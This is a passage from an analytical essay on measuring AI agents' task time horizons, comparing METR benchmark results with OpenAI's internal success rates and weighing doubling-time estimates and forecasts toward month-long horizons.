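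But a constant acceptance rate would leave the doubling time unchanged. The gap would widen if maintainers rejected long solutions more often than short ones, which seems likely, since longer code gives them more to object to. It would narrow if newer models wrote code that maintainers liked better.

### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published success rates for the work its own researchers give to agents. These come closer to a direct test than anything in METR's suite, because the researchers wanted the work done. The latest figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from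 13%.

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI described its general approach in a September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably favors tasks with a clear result, which agents tend to be better at. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September figures aren't exactly comparable with the later ones.

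The condition "without human intervention" also affects the comparison with METR's results. METR's agents get no help either, but nobody is watching them who might step in. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have finished by itself, or may interrupt because they have changed their mind about what they want. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so including them more than doubles the number of successes.

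This helps to explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, whereas the success rates in the November report are for agents working alone.

The two bands are enough to draw a rough success curve like METR's for each month. The last two rows of this table come from placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

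| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these curves, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The curve flattened, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's suite, here because success improved more on the longer tasks. The 80% figures are also extrapolated to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the two bands.

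Using METR's typical slope of 0.6 for both months avoids this problem. It gives 1.7 doublings in the shorter band and 2.1 in the longer one over seven months, or one doubling every three to four months. Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's own tasks, which are mostly software. So if the success rates can be taken at face value, agents seem to have improved at OpenAI's delegated work about as fast as they did on the benchmark.

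### Did the agents improve, or did the requests change?

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes the same point, that better choices about what to delegate could account for part of it.

The effect could be large because success varies widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for model inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the requests to two fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any model improving. That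 rise is about half the increase OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

Delegation can also change in the other direction. As people come to trust agents, they may hand over jobs they used to keep, and some of those will be harder than their length suggests. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

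That finding is about users outside OpenAI, and longer requests would be counted in a longer band, so they wouldn't lower the success rate in a shorter one. Still, it is evidence that people became more ambitious, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's researchers improved their results just by picking easy jobs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same requests to separate the two.

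### Naam's 33-fold gap

On 21 November, the writer Ramez Naam used these data to make a much more pessimistic argument. He calculates that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one seen inside Google, whose data come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the original AI 2027 scenario, he finds ratios of 111 and 114.

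The long horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the horizon it would be expected to have on METR's tasks. The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning that each uses an estimate for the same model as the company's internal data. He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

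Working backwards gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure looks reasonable because it is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two bands above. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, his model-matched horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is harder to accept. It is an 80% horizon, yet it almost equals METR's longest 50% horizon for public models on TH2, 27 hours. On TH1.1, METR's 80% horizons for recent models were between a fifth and a tenth of their 50% horizons. If that holds on TH2, the best public models have an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 5.4 hours, which is 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, instead of 133 times.

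So using a figure based on METR's own measurements shrinks the largest ratio by a factor of five or more, but a gap remains. A manager who read that an agent could do five-hour tasks with 80% reliability would be right to feel misled if it managed only 12-minute ones.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection Naam addresses is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting ECI scores into hours magnifies errors. At about five points per doubling, a score that is ten points too high makes the horizon four times too long. The conversion is also least certain for the strongest models, whose horizons TH1.1 can't measure reliably. The objection is strong against the ratios of 133 and 177 but weaker against the general finding, because METR's own figures also leave a large gap.

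Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be weak evidence about the best models. Such a lead could explain part of the larger ratios, but it can't explain the model-matched ones, which compare each company's models with themselves.

Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of all its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share is weighted by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It doesn't include success rates for tasks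 of a given length, so it can't be converted into a horizon.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. However, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company can also speed up its research with agents that need a lot of supervision, so the result doesn't show that Claude has a longer horizon on real work than OpenAI's models do.

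The objection about impossible tasks may be the most important one for an 80% horizon. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher at OpenAI might ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be in someone else's system, or to reach a speed that the hardware doesn't allow. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon becomes one-fifth as long, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third. If 20% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to zero, however good the agent is.

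A person would also fail at the impossible requests, so it is misleading to count all of these failures as a shortfall in AI. They are still failures for someone planning to rely on an agent, though. An agent that wastes hours on an impossible job without saying so has done worse than a colleague who raises the problem after ten minutes.

METR's and OpenAI's hours may also not be comparable, because METR's baseliners are new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. METR's contractors needed about 80 extra minutes on small fixes. Adding that to OpenAI's 12-minute horizon gives about 92 minutes and reduces Naam's ratio from 33 to about four. Four small fixes in one repository are weak evidence for such a large correction. But together with impossible requests and unnecessary interventions, the correction could plausibly account for most of the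 33-fold gap without any error in METR's measurements.

Naam's argument holds up only as a practical warning that a horizon based on how long tidy tasks take newcomers is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unaided for an expert on a live project. METR gives much the same advice on its page. Naam's further claim that the gap is growing every month needs separate evidence.

### Work that depends on judgment

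Success rates on delegated tasks also leave out much of the messiest research work, because people keep it for themselves. In its September report, OpenAI classified its agents' text output by research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

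METR tried to include more real work in its November update. Kinniment and colleagues report that on coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The models did much worse on the tasks that called for judgment, which were designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. A coding agent can run its tests thousands of times during training, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

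OpenAI's researchers have similar complaints. In interviews for the November report, they criticized the agents' research judgment and what they called "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

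Those are impressions from people inside one company, but they fit METR's finding that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The rate of improvement is unclear. When METR's staff consider none of the agents' evaluation designs useful, the success rate is zero, and no success curve can give a 50% horizon. It would therefore make no sense to say that agents' horizon for designing evaluations is a tenth or a hundredth of their coding horizon.

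### A constant discount or a growing one?

For technical work that people already delegate, a roughly constant discount fits the evidence better, at least at 50% success. In March, the implied 50% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks was 51 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, 14 times as long. In October, OpenAI's figure was 2 hours 13 minutes, and METR's best figure in November was 27 hours, 12 times as long.

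The near-match is partly luck. METR used different task suites for its two figures, the models come from different companies, and each of OpenAI's horizons is based on two success rates. It would not be surprising if any of these numbers were off by a factor of two. But if the horizon on real work had not grown while the benchmark horizon more than doubled, the ratio between them would have risen from 14 to about 32. The similar trends on messier and tidier tasks in the original suite also suggest that the two horizons have grown together.

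At METR's current rate, a 12-fold gap is about 13 months of progress. This would mean that agents working alone on a researcher's real tasks in late 2026 could do about what the benchmark results had indicated a year earlier. That delay is long for an employer deciding what to automate this quarter, but it matters much less than the doubling time for a forecast that runs to 2030.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion because he uses the horizon at 80% success. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The two-band curves support his conclusion, since they imply that the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% from March to October. If that reflects what agents can do, they are getting better at occasionally finishing long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and the gap is growing for anyone who needs dependable work.

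The 80% horizon may also be growing slowly because a fixed share of requests is impossible. Success on short tasks would then approach a ceiling below 100%, and the 80% horizon would stop growing as the agent got close to that ceiling. Errors in the estimated human times, which also shorten METR's 80% horizons, could have a similar effect. OpenAI could check by having people attempt a sample of the short tasks that agents fail. Until someone does, the evidence for a growing gap at 80% is weaker than the evidence for a stable gap at 50%.

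The constant discount also applies only to the task lengths in the data, which go up to about a working day. Longer projects involve more of what agents find hard, such as changing goals and decisions whose results arrive weeks later. A discount of 12 on a four-hour task could easily be 50 on a month's work. The gap would then widen as agents moved on to longer projects, even if it stayed the same at each task length.

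## Can the doubling rate be extrapolated?

For a forecast to 2030, the doubling time matters more than a one-year lag between benchmark results and real work. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, but tenfold if they double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate. Anyone who extends METR's line has to pick a rate and assume it will last.

### From seven months to 3.6

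METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. But only six data points supported the faster rate, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling about every three and a half months.

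Two estimates from late 2026 also support a faster rate. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start building their own software, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted METR's data for frontier models released between 2023 and April 2026 and got a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154). In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months on the new TH2 suite (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9).

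| Source | Models | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 6.8 months | 3.4-fold |
| METR | since 2023 | TH1 | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold |
| METR | since 2023 | TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Malo and colleagues | 2023 to April 2026 | TH1.1 | 4.2 months | 7.1-fold |
| METR | since 2024 | TH1 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| METR | since 2024 | TH1.1 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
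| Kinniment and colleagues | public models, November 2026 | TH2 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the trend line's starting date than on the task suite. In METR's January 2026 figures, starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either suite, while switching from TH1 to TH1.1 shortens it by about a fifth.

Rates for a single year are even less stable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had calculated 143 days for 2024. Someone who chooses the starting date after seeing the chart can get almost any doubling time between three and seven months.

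The choice of curve also matters, because it affects the newest models most. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the largest reduction in a horizon was 35%. Suppose horizons appear to double every four months for two years, or six times in all. If the last model's horizon is really 35% shorter, horizons doubled only 5.4 times, or about once every four and a half months.

Time horizons from different suites shouldn't be joined into one trend line. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1. In November, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on TH2. If the leading model came out between September and November, those two figures imply one doubling every six to eight months. This apparent sharp slowdown may just mean that TH2 gives the same model a shorter horizon. At Kinniment and colleagues' rate, a model from February should have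 a horizon of only five to seven hours on TH2.

The November interval is wide, running from a doubling time of 2.1 months (52-fold growth in a year) to one of 4.9 months (5.5-fold growth). The old long-run doubling time of seven months is still well outside it, so it poorly describes recent growth on METR's tasks, unless experts have overestimated the times for the longest tasks.

### Curves that agree about the past

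METR's trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but other curves also pass close to the points. If y is the logarithm (base 2) of the horizon and t is time, the main candidates are:

- **Steady exponential:** y = a + bt. The doubling time is always 1/b.
- **Exponential with a break:** y follows one straight line up to some date and a steeper one after it.
- **Faster than exponential:** for example, y = a + bt + ct², with c above zero. Each doubling takes less time than the last.
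- **Levelling off:** y follows an S-shaped curve and approaches a ceiling.

METR compared three curves on models released up to March 2025, according to its page of current horizons. The exponential fit much better than either a line, in which the horizon grows by a fixed number of minutes each year, or a hyperbola, in which it becomes infinite on a particular date. METR has seen no slowdown, so it doesn't fit an S-curve, which would level off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

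In February 2026, Moss tested four curves on the newer TH1.1 data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Each version of his item-response model assumed that agents' ability follows one of these curves over time. In the "linear" version, ability rises in a straight line, so the time horizon in hours grows exponentially. Growth speeds up in the quadratic version, can speed up or slow down in the power-law version, and has a ceiling in the saturating version.

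All four fit about equally well. Moss compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, and the scores were too close to show which was best. But their forecasts differ by years. The brackets in the next table give 95% intervals.

| Curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
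| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss's dates only make sense if a month means about 720 hours, counted around the clock, instead of the 167 working hours METR uses. The difference is 2.1 doublings, so at his doubling time of 4.3 months, the linear model would reach a working month about nine months earlier than he gives, around December 2027.

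The curves are hard to tell apart because there are so few models. METR has thousands of runs, but each model adds only one point to the trend, and METR had re-estimated just 14 models when it released TH1.1. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data contained no information about that date, so his estimate of it did not change from his starting assumptions.

Kwa commented that including older models, back to GPT-2, might rule out some of the four curves. Moss added them and found that all four still fit about equally well. With the older models included, the trend bends in 2024, and a single smooth curve doesn't fit that bend well. A line with a break might have fit better, but Moss didn't try one because each statistical model took a long time to run.

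In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to data up to a certain date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is closer to real forecasting than Moss's method. Across METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a set of maths benchmarks, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

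Epoch AI's result is good evidence against a single steady rate since 2023. It is weaker evidence about the future, because several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, based on WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it may test different skills from the ones companies have trained most heavily.

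If growth were still accelerating, adding the newest models should keep shortening the estimated doubling time, but so far it hasn't clearly done so. Malo and colleagues added models up to April 2026 and got a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131. But they followed METR's rule of leaving out horizons above 16 hours, which removes the highest point and makes acceleration harder to see. The 3.6-month estimate from TH2 is longer than the 2.9 months METR found for models since 2024 on TH1.1, but its interval includes 2.9.

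Later data have therefore weakened the case for one steady doubling rate since 2019, but they don't show whether the rate rose once in 2024 or is still rising. The 50% horizons show no levelling off yet, but an S-curve would look the same as an exponential until it neared its ceiling.

### Why growth might have to speed up

Kwa accepts one argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, should be able to handle tasks of any length. Its success rate would never fall to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AGI ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential before then.

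Whether AGI would have an infinite time horizon depends on how capable AGI is supposed to be. METR's human baseliners had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so an AI that exactly matched them would have the same horizon. An AI with an infinite horizon would have to succeed at least half the time even on projects where most individuals fail. The argument works better for a horizon measured relative to people, which becomes infinite once the AI is at least as reliable as they are at every task length.

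It also does not show when the speed-up should begin. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reached several years, and a speed-up that late would make little difference to a forecast for 2028.

The AI Futures Project uses METR's data to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming. Its model has a parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", that sets how far future growth departs from a steady exponential. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing this parameter alone can move the first automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

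A simplified model shows how one number can have such a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months in total. If r is below 1, even an infinite number of doublings takes only D / (1 − r) months. With D at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after three years.

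Moss mentions 125 years as the horizon associated with the automated coder. That is about 250,000 working hours, or 13.2 doublings from 27 hours. In the next table, the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and only r varies.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the next four doublings | Time to reach 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 12 months | 2.2 years |
| Equal | 14 months | 4 years |
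| 10% longer | 17 months | 7.6 years |
| 20% longer | 19 months | 15 years |

Over the next four doublings, the first three cases differ by only about four months, which noise in a few models' horizons could easily hide. By the time the horizon reaches 125 years, they differ by more than five years. We can learn fairly soon from METR's chart whether horizons are still growing quickly, but we can't use it to determine this parameter in time to help the forecast much.

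More direct evidence suggests that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's assessment of Anthropic, discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

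*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) It gives a wide interval for the change in pace, about 1.3 to 3 times.

A single doubling of research speed doesn't show that the next one will come sooner. Each gain in capability may also take more research than the last, which would cancel some of the benefit of faster research. If the time horizon on METR's tasks had been doubling every four months and progress then became twice as fast, the new doubling time would be two months, just below the bottom of the November interval. But the November estimate includes models from before the speed-up and covers only public models, so a recent acceleration inside one company might barely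 affect it yet.

### Why growth might slow down

Growth sped up because companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning around 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that this boost was temporary. Its best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027.

If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, a company can give it ten times as much by raising the total only 9%. If it already uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. As the share grows, a company can no longer scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computing power, and further increases depend on buying more chips.

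The post also argues that companies can't keep increasing chip spending at the current rate for long after 2030, because they would have to spend trillions of dollars. It cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found that computing power and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. If the two kept growing at the same rate as each other, but that rate fell to 1.5-fold a year, horizons would double about every 20 months.

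Recent growth suggests that time horizons are only loosely linked to computing power, though. As the post itself points out, horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in computing power. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they were about ten times as long as they would have been if they had doubled every seven months. Companies found a better way to use their chips, and they could find another. These arguments make a slowdown likely at some point, but they are a poor basis for predicting which year it will happen.

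Running costs could also limit growth. Toby Ord has argued that recent progress comes mainly from inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power each time it does a task. The post cites this as another reason to expect a slowdown, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt has published a response. METR checks that each model has enough budget for its attempts, so its chart shows what agents can do when money is not the main obstacle, and a longer horizon could partly reflect higher spending.

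Whether employers use an agent depends partly on how its cost compares with wages. Suppose an agent charges $2 for a task that a person would do in an hour for $200. If the agent's price per hour of human work doubled each time its time horizon doubled, it would cost as much as the person after 6.6 doublings, or two years at METR's latest rate. The time horizon would keep rising, but employers would save no money by using the agent for its longest tasks.

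However, the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks on Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. So an ability may be too expensive to use when it first appears on METR's chart and cheap a year later. High running costs are more likely to delay the use of agents with long horizons than to stop horizons from growing.

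Some people think growth has already slowed but that the 50% horizon doesn't show it. One commenter under *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* saw three phases in METR's 80% horizons: little progress after GPT-4, a fast rise from reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another pointed out that although Opus 4.6's 50% result had caused a stir, its 80% result was close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's internal data, which Naam uses to argue against extrapolation, also show slow growth at 80%. But a curve that is too shallow can lower METR's 80% figures, and impossible requests can lower OpenAI's, so these results are a warning sign more than a measured slowdown.

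### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some extrapolations of METR's trend can now be checked, and the trend in the original paper was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been about eight hours. METR's figure was up to 27 hours, more than three times as long.

Forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth did badly in 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the superexponential line from AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached 27 minutes on the same suite, about a ninth of the projected length. Another commenter said AI 2027 had also forecast a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August, when the best model was at 75%.

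ryan_greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR didn't measure one above eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Extending the 2019–2025 trend would have given a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

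| Forecast | Predicted horizon | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 trend, extended to November 2026 | about 8 hours | up to 27 hours (TH2) |
| AI 2027's superexponential line, end of 2025, at 80% success | 4 hours | 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 (TH1) |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | up to 27 hours in November (TH2) |
| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours | up to 27 hours in November (TH2) |

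The original median looks far better than the revision, but the result comes from TH2, whereas METR was using TH1 when Cotra made the January forecast and TH1.1 when she revised it. If the same models would have had horizons twice as long on the older suites, the comparable figure would be 54 hours, above her original 80th percentile but well short of 100 hours. Neither older suite can measure horizons that long, so nobody can make the exact comparison.

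Cotra had good reasons to revise her forecast. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of fast progress were still to come. But her revision shows that a single result near the top of a suite can move a forecast a lot. Her January method, which started from the long-run trend and allowed for a faster recent rate, worked better than reacting to the newest model.

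So far, a steady exponential with a doubling time of about four months would have given the best forecast. The time horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months. This is partly hindsight, since few people would have predicted exactly that rate in early 2025, and the change of task suite could have raised or lowered it.

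### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month of 167 hours is the milestone that Kwa and colleagues used for their forecast, and it is now close enough for a short calculation:

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

The next table multiplies this by each of four doubling times, counting from the release of the model with the 27-hour horizon. The last column assumes the model came out in September 2026.

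| Doubling time | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (low end of METR's interval) | 5.5 months | early 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | 9.5 months | mid-2027 |
| 4.9 months (high end of METR's interval) | 13 months | autumn 2027 |
| 7 months (the old long-run rate) | 18 months | spring 2028 |

Even the latest of these dates is before 2030, the date Kwa gives for this milestone on the long-run trend. Horizons are already longer than that trend predicted, so they would reach the milestone before 2030 even if they grew no faster than that trend from now on.

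With so few doublings left, an error in the starting point matters about as much as an error in the rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, the milestone is about 14 months away if errors in the human times mean that the 27-hour horizon is really 12 hours, and about five months away if it is really 62 hours. The doubling time matters most in a long forecast, but errors in the human times also matter when forecasting the next year.

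The 80% horizon is shorter, perhaps three to five hours. Reaching 167 hours would take five or six doublings, or 18 to 21 months at the current rate, if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

Kwa's doubts about what a three-year horizon would mean also apply to a one-month horizon, because TH1.1 has no collaborative tasks. An agent that does 167 hours' worth of tasks from a complete written specification might do badly at a job where it has to find out halfway through that a client wants something different.

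Agents' time horizons already depend heavily on how precisely the tasks are specified. In March 2026, Cotra wrote that agents seemed to have horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler or porting an existing game, which would take a person weeks or months. The best horizon at the time on METR's less precisely specified tasks was about 12 hours. The same agents could be nearly at a month-long horizon or several doublings away, depending on how much of the planning somebody else has done.

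Cotra also doubts whether many month-long tasks exist in the sense that one-hour tasks do. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project can often go faster with a written design and several people working on separate pieces. Projects that take years of work nearly always have to be divided.

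This creates a problem for METR's definition, which excludes work that people can easily split into independent pieces. If METR applies that rule strictly to month-long tasks, it may be left with unusual ones, like a mathematician's work on a single conjecture. If it relaxes the rule, an agent could pass by doing many shorter tasks and keeping good records. Both kinds of task would be useful to measure, but success on one is only weak evidence of success on the other.

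If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, horizons could rise very quickly after a certain point. Cotra imagines agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks. Some could manage a project while others work on its parts, and together they might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people would, so the approach might work for many software projects.

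One very large project shows how hard it would be to judge success at that scale. In autumn 2026, developers using AI agents released the Craft suite, 12 open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public work, and at least 61% of the recorded changes credited an AI. That much code looks like many years of human work. But the project's own plans listed nine of the programs as alpha versions and the other three as even earlier, with a median rating of 50% ready for real work. A pass-or-fail test would probably fail all 12. Hundreds of outsiders also proposed changes, so it would be hard to say how much the agents had done alone.

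Tom Cunningham, Kwa's colleague at METR, has suggested measuring such work instead by the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose ten people could finish a project that would take one person 167 hours in three eight-hour days, while a one-hour task takes an hour however many people are available. The project is then 7.4 doublings longer than the task in one person's time, but only 4.6 doublings longer in team time. If agents' horizons doubled every four months in team time, METR's chart would show a doubling about every two and a half months over the same range, so steady progress in team time would look like acceleration in one person's time.
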